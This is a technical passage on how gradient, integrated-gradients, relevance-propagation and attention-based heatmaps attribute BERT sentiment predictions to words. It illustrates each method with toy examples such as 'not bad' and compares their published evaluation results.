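The first score comes in several versions. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar, 2021) describes the mean of the absolute values, which is the L1 norm divided by 768. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses the L1 norm or the squared L2 norm because, unlike the plain L2 norm, these add up across word pieces, so the scores of "charm" and "##less" sum to the score of "charmless".

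No version of the norm has a sign, so it can't show whether a word supports or opposes a class. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) show how misleading this can be in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, using an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads word by word) trained on SST. When they ranked the words of 2,210 test sentences by squared gradient for the class "very positive", the top ten included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully".

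Gradient times input has a sign. It estimates how much the margin would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stayed the same all the way. In the toy function for "not bad", both inputs equal 1, so the scores are the slopes, 5 for "not" and 3 for "bad". They match the removal scores only because each slope in the toy function stays constant as its input falls to zero. In BERT, the slope usually changes along the way.

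### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the simplest case where the slope misleads. Their function is

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient norm and gradient times input are both zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1.

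When a sentiment classifier is confident, the gradients of its output probability can be very small. At a logit margin of 7, they are all close to zero. This does little harm, because rescaling the colours gives the same heatmap as the gradients of the margin.

The margin itself can also be flat. In the "awful, awful" example, where one copy of the word is enough to bring the margin to −3, we can write the margin as −3 × min(1, a + b), with a and b for the two copies. With both copies present, the function is flat, so both words score zero, and rescaling can't change that. Attention can flatten in a similar way. Once softmax has put nearly all the weight on one token, a small change in its input scores hardly changes that weight.

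### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the slope over a whole path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the text x, and the token's score is the average slope times the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\sum_{d=1}^{768}(x_{i,d}-x'_{i,d})\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,d}}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

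As α rises from 0 to 1, every token's embedding moves from its baseline to its actual value, reaching the halfway point at α = 0.5. For "awful, awful" with a baseline of zero, the slope for each copy is −3 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each copy scores −1.5. For "not bad", the slope for "not" is −1 + 6α, which averages 2 over the path, and the slope for "bad" is −3 + 6α, which averages 0.

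The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. It is the counterpart of efficiency for Shapley values, and it rules out the failure in the saturation example, because if only one input differs from the baseline and the output changes, that input's score must equal the whole change.

In both examples the scores equal the Shapley values. For "not bad", this is because the toy function only multiplies variables together, and integrated gradients and the Shapley value both split a product of k variables into k equal parts. The two methods can differ on other functions. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each input half. They consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

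The gap can appear even when the classifier's output for every real text is unchanged. If the interaction in the toy function were 6n²b instead of 6nb, all four margins would stay the same, because n is either 0 or 1 in any real text.

| Interaction | Word | Removal | Shapley value | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6nb | not | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| | bad | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
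| 6n²b | not | 5 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| | bad | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1 |

Removal scores and Shapley values use only the four texts, so they don't change. The gradient methods also use values of n between 0 and 1, which no text produces. With integrated gradients, "bad" goes from blank to counting against the positive label. BERT's output between real inputs can vary in the same way on a much larger scale, because fine-tuning adjusts its output on real sentences and nothing trains it directly on the points in between.

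### The path between the baseline and the text

The straight line is one of many possible paths. Restoring the words of "not bad" one at a time gives two others, the orderings that Shapley values average over. If "not" is restored first, it scores −1 and "bad" scores 3; if "bad" is restored first, it scores −3 and "not" scores 5. Both pairs add up to 2, as do the straight line's scores of 2 and 0, so completeness can't be used to decide which is right.

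Symmetry is the reason to choose the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which replaces the straight line with another path, symmetry is the only one of Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms that other paths can break.

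Their broader uniqueness claim needs correcting. They state that path methods whose paths move each input from baseline to text without reversing are the only methods that satisfy four conditions: completeness, linearity, a zero score for inputs the function ignores, and equal scores for networks that compute the same function. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives a counterexample with the function x₁x₂, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). A path that raises x₂ to 1, then raises x₁ to 1, then lowers x₂ back to 0 gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of −1, although x₂ is zero at both ends. This method meets all four conditions even though its path reverses. Sarpong and Commey add that every uniqueness proof for integrated gradients fixes the kind of method and the path in advance. The proofs therefore give good reason to choose the straight line over other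 paths, but weaker reason to use a path method at all.

The main complaint about using the straight line for text is that its intermediate points are not words. Halfway along, "this movie was not bad" is five vectors that match nothing in the vocabulary. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, worries that these vectors may have no clear meaning, or a different meaning from the original sentence. His variant moves one word at a time from its baseline to its real embedding while keeping every other word fixed.

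This variant changes what the score measures as well as the path. If a word's score is the sum over its 768 numbers, completeness along that word's path makes the score equal to the margin of the full text minus the margin with that word at its baseline. With [MASK] as the baseline, this is the occlusion score. The toy function again gives 5 and 3, and two runs of the model per word would give the same numbers without any gradients. Enguehard reports that the variant works very well on various models and datasets. Some of that success may come from measuring the effect of removing a word, which many heatmap tests also measure.

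Discretized variants, such as *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024), move all the words together but bend the path so that its intermediate points lie close to the embeddings of real words. The gradients then come from points more like the inputs the model was trained on. But each word's path now passes near other words, and the choice of those words can affect its score.

### The baseline and the number of steps

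Every integrated-gradients score compares the text with a baseline, so a poor baseline makes the whole heatmap unreliable. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, because the scores then sum to roughly the model's output for the text. For text they suggest the zero vector, and *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes a zero vector with 20 steps as common practice in language research. But the zero vector is not the embedding of any token. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no discernible pattern in one set of integrated-gradients scores and suggests the zero baseline may be the cause. It describes choosing a better baseline as an open problem.

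The usual alternatives are a text made of [PAD] tokens and a text made of [MASK] tokens. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* compares the model's output on the two:

| Baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All [MASK] | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All [PAD] | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

If a 100-token text had an output of 2, its scores would add up to 1.93 with [MASK] as the baseline and to only 0.88 with [PAD]. [MASK] is clearly closer to neutral for texts of 25 tokens or more, but at ten tokens neither baseline is clearly closer.

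*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses [MASK] as the baseline for a language model trained to fill in masked tokens, on the grounds that [MASK] had come to represent "no information at this position" during training. This argument partly applies to BERT, which was also trained to fill in masks. But pre-training hid only 15% of BERT's tokens, so a sentence consisting entirely of [MASK] is unlike any of its training inputs. [MASK] is probably still the best of the three baselines for BERT, and checking the margin at the baseline takes one run.

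Researchers often keep [CLS] and [SEP] in the baseline so that it has the form of a normal input. These tokens are then the same in the baseline and the input, so they always score zero, whatever the model does with them.

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues report needing 20 to 300 gradient calculations. In the toy example, 20 evenly spaced points that end at the full text give "not" 2.15 and "bad" 0.15, which total 2.30, although the margin is 2. Using the midpoint of each interval instead gives the exact answer here. Completeness provides a check that few other methods have. If the sum of the scores is far from f(x) − f(x′), the calculation needs more steps. A small gap is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate, because errors on different words can cancel.

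### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) runs the classifier once, rather than at many steps along a path. It treats the margin as a quantity called relevance and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, to the tokens. Each layer should pass on as much relevance as it received. This conservation principle makes the token scores add up to the margin.

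For a linear step, where each number in a layer is a weighted sum of numbers a_i in the layer below, the basic rule is

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j,\qquad z_j=\sum_k a_k w_{kj}+b_j$$

Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed. If one input contributed 3 and another −1, so that z_j is 2, and the relevance arriving from above is 4, the inputs get 6 and −2. The small number ε prevents division by zero, and the bias b_j absorbs some relevance, so conservation is only approximate. Relevance passes unchanged through functions that act on each number separately, such as ReLU.

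The rule also applies to the sums at residual connections, where it can become unstable. If the two parts are 5 and −4.9, their sum is 0.1, so a relevance of 1 splits into 50 and −49. These shares still add up to 1, but the token scores further down are computed from two large numbers that nearly cancel. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) describes this problem and addresses it by normalising the two shares.

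BERT also contains operations that the basic rule doesn't cover. Attention applies a softmax to products of queries and keys, then multiplies the values by the resulting weights. LayerNorm divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries. An early approach, in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), replaced softmax and LayerNorm with linear approximations and redistributed the leftover constant equally. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) reports that this and similar variants can be numerically unstable.

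### Holding attention and normalisation constant

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, started from the fact that gradient times input is itself a way of propagating relevance. That let them calculate where relevance gets lost. In LayerNorm, the relevance that comes out at the bottom is

$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

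With a variance of 1 and an ϵ of 0.000001, only about a millionth of the relevance remains after normalisation. This is because doubling a vector doesn't change its normalised version, so the output has no slope in the vector's own direction, which is the only direction gradient times input measures.

This affects ordinary gradient heatmaps of BERT, because BERT normalises the summed input embedding before the first layer. Multiplying the gradient by that sum gives close to zero for every token. Multiplying it by the word vector alone gives a nonzero score, but the combined score of the token's position and segment vectors almost exactly cancels it, so its sign is hard to interpret as the word's own effect.

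Attention breaks conservation for a different reason. Token vectors enter it twice, once as content and once through the weights, and gradient times input counts both in full. The toy function's scores of 5 and 3 add up to 8 because of the same double counting.

Ali and colleagues propose holding the attention weights and the normalisation factor constant during the backward pass. Both operations then become linear, and the basic rule applies. For attention from token j to tokens i with weights p_ij, it reads

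$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j)$$

A programmer only has to tell the software not to compute gradients through those two quantities and then run gradient times input.

Their tests on transformer classifiers started with a text made entirely of unknown-word tokens and restored the real words in order of score, highest first. The table gives the area under the curve of the correct label's probability, so higher is better.

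| Scores used for the order | SST-2 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| Normalisation constant | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from LayerNorm. Holding only the attention weights constant helps slightly on SST-2 and hurts slightly on IMDb.

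Holding the attention weights constant also has a drawback, which could be serious for negation. Suppose an invented attention head has one-number value vectors, with 0 for "not" and −3 for "bad". The weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so the output is −1.2. Without "not", the weight on "bad" would be 1 and the output would be −3. Including "not" therefore raises the output by 1.8, entirely because it reduces the weight on "bad". But if the weights are held constant, the method attributes the whole −1.2 to "bad" and nothing to "not".

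### AttnLRP and its results

AttnLRP sends relevance through the attention weights as well. It splits each product evenly between its two factors, so in this example −0.6 goes to the value of "bad" and −0.6 to the weight on it. To carry relevance through softmax, from the weights p to the raw attention scores s, Achtibat and colleagues derive the rule

$$R(s_i)=s_i\Bigl(R(p_i)-p_i\sum_k R(p_k)\Bigr)$$

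Raw scores of 0.405 for "not" and 0 for "bad" would give the weights above. With these scores, "not" gets 0.15 and "bad" gets nothing further. The sign for "not" is now right, but the amount is small next to 1.8, and half of it goes to the attending token's query. Softmax received −0.6 and passed on 0.15. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the difference to a hidden bias, since softmax produces nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero. For LayerNorm, they keep the rule of Ali and colleagues.

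Relevance methods were tested on IMDb with LLaMa 2-7b, a much larger language model than BERT. Words were removed in order of relevance and in the reverse order, and the score was the area between the two curves. AttnLRP scored 2.50, constant attention weights 1.72, integrated gradients 1.23 and gradient times input 0.12.

The advantage largely disappears on BERT. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares both sets of rules with removal scores on BERT-base, fine-tuned on SST and IMDb. On SST, the correlation with removal scores was 0.52 with constant attention weights and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On IMDb, it was 0.26 and 0.25. In a test much like the one on LLaMa, AttnLRP was slightly ahead on SST (0.83 against 0.79) and behind on IMDb (6.36 against 6.75). The softmax rule reduced agreement with removal scores most in the middle and later layers.

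Importance means different things under conservation and removal, so a low correlation with removal is not in itself an error. Even exact Shapley values would differ from removal scores on "not bad". But the results show that AttnLRP's extra rules are no clear improvement for BERT sentiment classifiers, despite the gains on LLaMa.

Results from other model families generally seem to be a poor guide. Arras and colleagues (2025) compared how often each method ranked the subject of a verb among the two highest-scoring tokens when a model chose between a singular and a plural verb. On BERT-base, the plain gradient norm tied with AttnLRP at 78%. On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP reached 88% and the gradient norm 28%. Although this task is not sentiment classification, the results are a reason not to choose a method for BERT based on scores from Llama.

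Another weakness of LRP, which gradients don't share, is that its scores can depend on the order in which a network computes the same function. In an example from You et al., three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, are multiplied to get 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, splitting the relevance evenly at each multiplication gives the inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives each input 8 in both cases.

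How much this matters depends on the purpose of the heatmap. The order of multiplication should not affect a heatmap meant to show what the classifier responds to. The difference could be acceptable in a heatmap meant to show how this particular network arrived at its output, although it is hard to see why the last number multiplied should get twice the credit. In BERT, the softmax between the two multiplications prevents this exact regrouping, so the example points to a possible problem there but does not measure it.

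### Relevance lost to positions, and other recent methods

BERT adds a position vector to each word vector, so part of the relevance that reaches the input belongs to the position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, prove that a heatmap which ignores this share breaks conservation. For position vectors that are learned and added at the input, as in BERT, they apply the basic rule to the sum of the word vector E_i and the position vector P_i:

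$$R(P_i)=P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i+E_i+\varepsilon}$$

Here z_i is the summed vector. If one of its entries is 2, with 3 coming from the word and −1 from the position, and that entry's relevance is also 2, then the word receives relevance 3 and the position −1.

For BERT the correction may be small. A program that stops at the summed embedding already includes the position's share in the token's score, though it can't show that share separately. The correction matters more in models that apply position information inside every attention layer, and Bakish and colleagues tested such models on sentiment. On LLaMa 2-7B fine-tuned on IMDb, adding positional relevance to AttnLRP raised the area under the activation curve from 0.779 to 0.796. Positional relevance alone came surprisingly close, at 0.771. Their final scores add up only the positive contributions, so the heatmap can't show which words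 counted against the label.

Other recent work makes propagation easier to run. Arras and colleagues (2025) showed that AttnLRP, too, reduces to gradient times input on a slightly modified network, which made it nearly twice as fast on BERT-base. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies relevance rules to the graph of elementary operations that software already records for computing gradients. Relevance moves back through an operation once every operation that used its output has sent relevance back. Using the existing graph avoids writing special code for each architecture, but someone still has to choose the rules.

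*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) instead carries the output-layer vector that represents the answer backwards through the network, with the activations frozen. At each attention head, preset weights divide the vector among the query, key and value paths. A token's score is the dot product of the resulting vector and the token's embedding. On IMDb with Llama-3.1-8B, blanking the highest-scoring tokens left a score of 69.3 for the correct answer, compared with 81.3 for integrated gradients and 84.4 when tokens were chosen at random. The method's formulas suit the newer Llama design, and older methods behave so differently on BERT and Llama that this ranking may not hold for BERT.

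### What a negative score means

The methods differ in whether a score can be negative at all, and in what it says if it is.

| Method | Sign | What the scores add up to | Meaning of a negative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | None | No fixed total | Cannot occur |
| Gradient times input | Yes | No fixed total | Stretching the word's vector slightly would lower the output |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Output minus baseline output | The word's move from baseline to text lowered the output, summed over the path |
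| LRP | Yes | Roughly the output | The propagation rules assign the word a share against the output |
| LRP with positions (Bakish and colleagues) | Positive parts only | No fixed total | Cannot occur |

Taking absolute values of signed scores, as some software does, discards the direction again.

The sign of a word's score depends on the chosen output. When Arras and colleagues applied LRP to their LSTM in 2017 with "very negative" as the target, "funny" and "romantic" got negative scores, while "horrible" and "disaster" got positive ones. If the target is the margin, a negative score always counts as evidence for the negative label.

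The sign of a word's score doesn't show whether the word itself is positive or negative. In "not bad", gradient times input gives "bad" a score of 3 because, once "not" is present, more of "bad" makes the toy text more positive.

Signed scores are most useful for words that should have no sentiment. Ali and colleagues used their rules to explain the margin of DistilBERT on SST-2 and ranked people's names by score. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. "Lee", "barry" and "coen" had the most positive scores, while "chan", "saddam hussein" and "castro" were among the most negative. A gradient norm could have shown that the classifier was sensitive to these names, but not which label each name favoured.

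## What attention weights do and do not show

BERT computes attention weights while classifying a text, whereas gradients and relevance scores take extra calculation afterwards. In the last layer, each of the 12 attention heads gives [CLS] one weight for every token, and the classifier uses only the vector at [CLS]. Averaging these weights over the heads and shading the words accordingly gives a heatmap with almost no extra computation. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, describe displaying attention weights as the easiest and most popular way to interpret a model's decisions.

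Attention weights have no sign, so they don't show whether a word supports a positive or a negative prediction. "Dreadful" and "charming" can get the same colour, and the heatmap looks the same whichever label it is meant to explain. The heatmap also leaves out much of what determines the vector at [CLS].

### Vector size, residual connections and mixing

Each attention weight multiplies a value vector, and the length of that vector matters as much as the weight. If a head puts a weight of 0.6 on [SEP] and 0.4 on "bad", but their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 3, the products have lengths of 0.06 and 1.2. A heatmap of the weights shows [SEP] in the darker colour, although "bad" contributes 20 times as much. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of the product, ‖αf(x)‖, where f(x) is the value vector after transformation by the layer's output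 matrix.

Residual connections let information bypass attention, and most influence in BERT seems to travel through them. Information collected in [CLS] over the first 11 layers passes into the twelfth through its residual connection, so it can determine the label without appearing in the last layer's attention weights.

Each layer mixes the tokens' vectors, so an attention weight on the position of "bad" in a late layer applies to a mixture of words. Abnar and Zuidema saw this effect in a six-layer transformer that they trained to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. They compared the attention weights of [CLS] with removal scores, which they computed by replacing one token at a time with the unknown-word token. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer and between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five.

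### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, three papers argued over whether attention weights explain predictions at all. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested an LSTM that reads the text in both directions and produces one vector h_t for each word. A single attention layer on top gives each vector a weight α_t, and the classifier uses the weighted sum:

$$\hat y=\sigma\Bigl(\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t h_t\Bigr)$$

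Here σ converts the result to a probability and θ is a learned vector. They reasoned that if attention explains the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and a very different set of weights should give a different prediction.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. For comparison, they tested a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

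| Attention compared with | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, LSTM | 0.38 to 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Removal scores, LSTM | 0.33 to 0.34 | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| Gradients, words processed separately | 0.69 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

Agreement is much better without mixing before attention, which suggests that mixing is a large part of the problem. Gradients and removal scores also generally agreed more with each other than with the LSTM's attention.

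For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the weights. On one negative film review, the LSTM's attention focused on "waste", and the model gave a 0.01 probability of "positive". They found another set of weights that focused on "was" instead and gave the same probability to two decimal places. Shuffling the original weights at random typically changed the probability by only 0.006. Across datasets, they could often find weights that differed from the originals almost as much as their measure allowed but changed the output by no more than 0.01.

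Different attention weights can give the same prediction because the prediction depends on a weighted average of the numbers θ·h_t, one for each position. If three positions have the values −5, −5 and 2, the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an average of −4.3, and the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give the same result. An LSTM can easily produce positions with the same value, because it carries information about a word such as "waste" into the vectors of neighbouring words.

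In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran the classification layer. Most of their models predicted star ratings for IMDb, Yelp or Amazon reviews. In one recurrent model that attended to whole sentences in its final layer, zeroing the highest sentence weight changed the predicted rating in 14.4% of IMDb reviews, compared with about 4% for another sentence chosen at random. The highest weight therefore carries some information, but in most reviews the predicted rating did not depend on that sentence alone.

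They then erased items from the top of a ranking down until the prediction changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. In every model that mixed information between words or sentences before the final attention layer, ranking by gradients beat ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace found the same pattern using correlations.

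In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but not their argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the model and searched for new ones separately for each review. An average IMDb review has 179 words and the search has to match only one output, so its success is unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

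"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the LSTM needed attention at all. With equal weights on every word, its F1 score fell from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb. SST is a poor dataset for settling whether attention weights explain predictions, because replacing the weights lowers the score so little there.

Next, they trained a full "adversary" model to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. On SST, it could make its attention almost arbitrarily different without losing accuracy. On IMDb, it also succeeded, but its predictions drifted further from the original's as its attention moved away, and its alternatives were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the weights from both models to a simple network that sees each word without its context:

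| Weights given to the simple network | F1, SST | F1, IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's ordinary weights pick out words that are useful for judging sentiment. But this test measures how useful the words are to another network, and the LSTM could have based its prediction on something else. Mixing would also produce low scores for the adversary, because an LSTM can attend to "was" and still get information about "waste", while a network that sees words separately gets only "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that their results should give pause to anyone who looks to the weights for one true, faithful account of a prediction.

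### What carries over to BERT

None of the three papers tested BERT. Their models have one or two attention layers, the last of which feeds the classifier directly, while BERT has 144 heads that feed into one another. The correlations and flip rates therefore don't transfer to BERT. The finding that equal weights do little harm doesn't transfer either, because an LSTM combines information from different words before the attention layer, whereas BERT uses attention to combine it. Equal weights in all 144 heads would stop any token from drawing more on one word than on another.

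The mixing explanation also applies to BERT, probably more strongly, since BERT mixes its tokens 12 times. On DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2, Abnar and Zuidema found a rank correlation of only 0.09 between last-layer attention and gradients. They used 100 sentences and a different correlation measure from Jain and Wallace, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the LSTM's 0.4. But it gives no reason to trust BERT's raw attention more than the LSTM's.

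### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's remedy, attention rollout, traces weights back through all the layers to the original words. It averages the heads in each layer into one matrix W, then mixes in the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection:

$$A_l=\tfrac12 W_l+\tfrac12 I,\qquad \tilde A_l=A_l\,\tilde A_{l-1}$$

Multiplying the matrices adds up every path from the last layer to each input token, with each path weighted by the product of its steps. The following invented example has two layers and the tokens [CLS], "not" and "bad", in that order. The first layer has

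$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.1&0.1\\0.2&0.6&0.2\\0.2&0.6&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.05&0.05\\0.1&0.8&0.1\\0.1&0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, [CLS] has weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which become 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 after the identity matrix is mixed in. The other rows do not matter, because the classifier uses only [CLS]. Its rollout scores are

$$0.6\,(0.9,\,0.05,\,0.05)+0.1\,(0.1,\,0.8,\,0.1)+0.3\,(0.1,\,0.3,\,0.6)=(0.58,\,0.20,\,0.22)$$

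In a heatmap of raw last-layer attention, "bad" is three times as dark as "not". Attention rollout, which also counts attention in earlier layers, makes them nearly equal because the position of "bad" had already drawn heavily on "not" in those layers. This indirect route through "bad" accounts for 0.09 of the 0.20 that rollout assigns to "not".

A related method, attention flow, treats the same numbers as pipe capacities and finds the most that can flow from [CLS] to each word. The smallest capacity along a path limits how much it contributes, instead of all the numbers along it being multiplied together. In this example, both words get 0.45.

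On the verb task, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with removal scores from 0.29 to 0.71, and flow raised it to 0.70. For DistilBERT on SST-2, rollout raised the correlation with gradients only from 0.09 to 0.13, and flow raised it to 0.14. The large gain for a small model on a grammar task does not seem to carry over to sentiment.

Rollout assumes that each layer keeps exactly half of every token's vector and that attention weights alone describe the other half. It ignores value vectors and feed-forward steps, and its scores have no sign, so they don't show whether a word pushes the prediction toward positive or negative sentiment. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which applies the method to regression models, interprets the scores as a description of rollout's approximation rather than of the transformer's actual vectors.

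### Adding vector lengths: GlobEnc

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, replace the attention weights in rollout with the lengths of the vectors that tokens contribute. For the contribution of token j to position i in one layer, they start from

$$z_{i\leftarrow j}=\sum_{h}\alpha^{h}_{ij}\,f^{h}(x_j)+\mathbf 1[i=j]\,x_i$$

The sum runs over the heads, and the last term adds the residual connection when a token contributes to its own position. LayerNorm then rescales each contribution using the standard deviation s of the complete vector at position i:

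$$g(z_{i\leftarrow j})=\frac{z_{i\leftarrow j}-\mathrm{mean}(z_{i\leftarrow j})}{s}\odot\gamma$$

where γ is a learned list of scaling factors, one for each of the 768 numbers. GlobEnc applies this for both LayerNorms in the layer, takes the length of the result, and combines the layers with rollout. It leaves out the feed-forward step.

The table shows how each component changed the rank correlation with gradient times input for BERT on SST-2. The gradient score here is the L2 norm of the 768 products, so it has no sign.

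| Scores combined by rollout | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 |
| Attention weights, half residual (standard rollout) | −0.24 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 |
| Vector lengths and actual residual | 0.73 |
| The same with the first LayerNorm | −0.21 |
| The same with both LayerNorms (GlobEnc) | 0.77 |

Standard rollout tends to rank words in the opposite order to gradients, and vector lengths account for most of the improvement. Less reassuringly, agreement with gradients falls from 0.73 to −0.21 when only one LayerNorm is included, then recovers when both are. Modarressi and colleagues speculate that extreme scaling factors in the two LayerNorms partly cancel, which would explain the drop, but the results still depend heavily on which components the method includes.

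The 0.77 measures how closely GlobEnc agrees with another heatmap, gradient times input. If gradient times input misses something the classifier relies on, GlobEnc can score well by missing it too.

### Gradient-weighted attention and value zeroing

The method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* addresses rollout's indifference to the label. For each attention weight, it computes the gradient of the chosen label's score and a relevance score from layer-wise relevance propagation. It multiplies the two, keeps only positive products, and averages them over the heads:

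$$\bar A_l=I+\operatorname{mean}_h\bigl(\nabla A_l\odot R_l\bigr)^{+},\qquad C=\bar A_L\cdots\bar A_2\bar A_1$$

The token scores are the [CLS] row of C. A head that attends strongly to a word but has no effect on the label adds nothing to these scores, and the "positive" and "negative" labels can have different heatmaps. But because the method discards negative products, a single heatmap can't show which words counted against its label.

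The evidence for the method on BERT comes from 200 film reviews in which people had marked the passages that supported the label. Whether it highlighted 10 words or 80, the method matched those passages better than rollout, raw attention and the other methods compared, which shows that its heatmaps are more plausible. The tests that removed high-scoring inputs and measured the change used only images.

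Value zeroing measures an effect inside the model instead. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced it, and *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) describes the steps. The researcher sets the value vector of token j to zero in one layer and compares the new vector at position i with the original:

$$c_{ij}=1-\cos\bigl(\tilde x_i,\;\tilde x_i^{\,\neg j}\bigr)$$

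The scores for each position are then rescaled to sum to one. Unlike removing a word from the text, the method leaves the input and earlier layers unchanged, so it doesn't require choosing a replacement for the word. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* reports better results for this method than for others in three kinds of evaluation, but notes that no gold standard exists for what happens inside a model.

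Value zeroing measures how much a token's vector changes, but for a sentiment heatmap, a large change in a vector need not change the label. The method also covers only one layer at a time, so combining the layers requires rollout, with its assumptions.

### Carrying separate vectors to the logits: DecompX

Combining vector lengths across layers loses information. Suppose one word contributes (2, 0) to a position and another contributes (0, 2). Both vectors have length 2, so a method based on lengths gives the words equal credit. If the next layer uses only the first number, the second word has no further effect, but the method still counts its length.

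Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by keeping the vectors. They write the vector at each position as a sum with one part for every input token k, and pass each part through the layer separately:

$$x_i=\sum_k x_{i\Leftarrow k},\qquad z_{i\Leftarrow k}=\sum_h\sum_j\alpha^h_{ij}\,x_{j\Leftarrow k}\,W^h+\omega_k b$$

Here W^h combines the head's value and output matrices. The bias b belongs to no particular token, so DecompX divides it among the tokens with weights ω_k, which are larger for parts that are long and aligned with the bias. DecompX handles LayerNorm as GlobEnc does.

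DecompX has to approximate the feed-forward step because its activation function is not linear. It replaces the function with a straight line through the origin and the point given by the actual input and output, then multiplies each token's contribution by the slope of that line. If two tokens contribute 3 and −1, the input is 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the slope is 1 and both contributions stay the same. If they contribute 3 and −4, the input is −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so both contributions become 0. The result then doesn't show that the second token cancelled the first. BERT uses a smoother function than ReLU, with much the same effect.

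After the last layer, the parts at [CLS] pass through the classifier, which gives each token a contribution to each logit. The contributions to a logit add up to it exactly. Subtracting each token's contribution to the "negative" logit from its contribution to the "positive" logit gives signed scores that add up to the margin.

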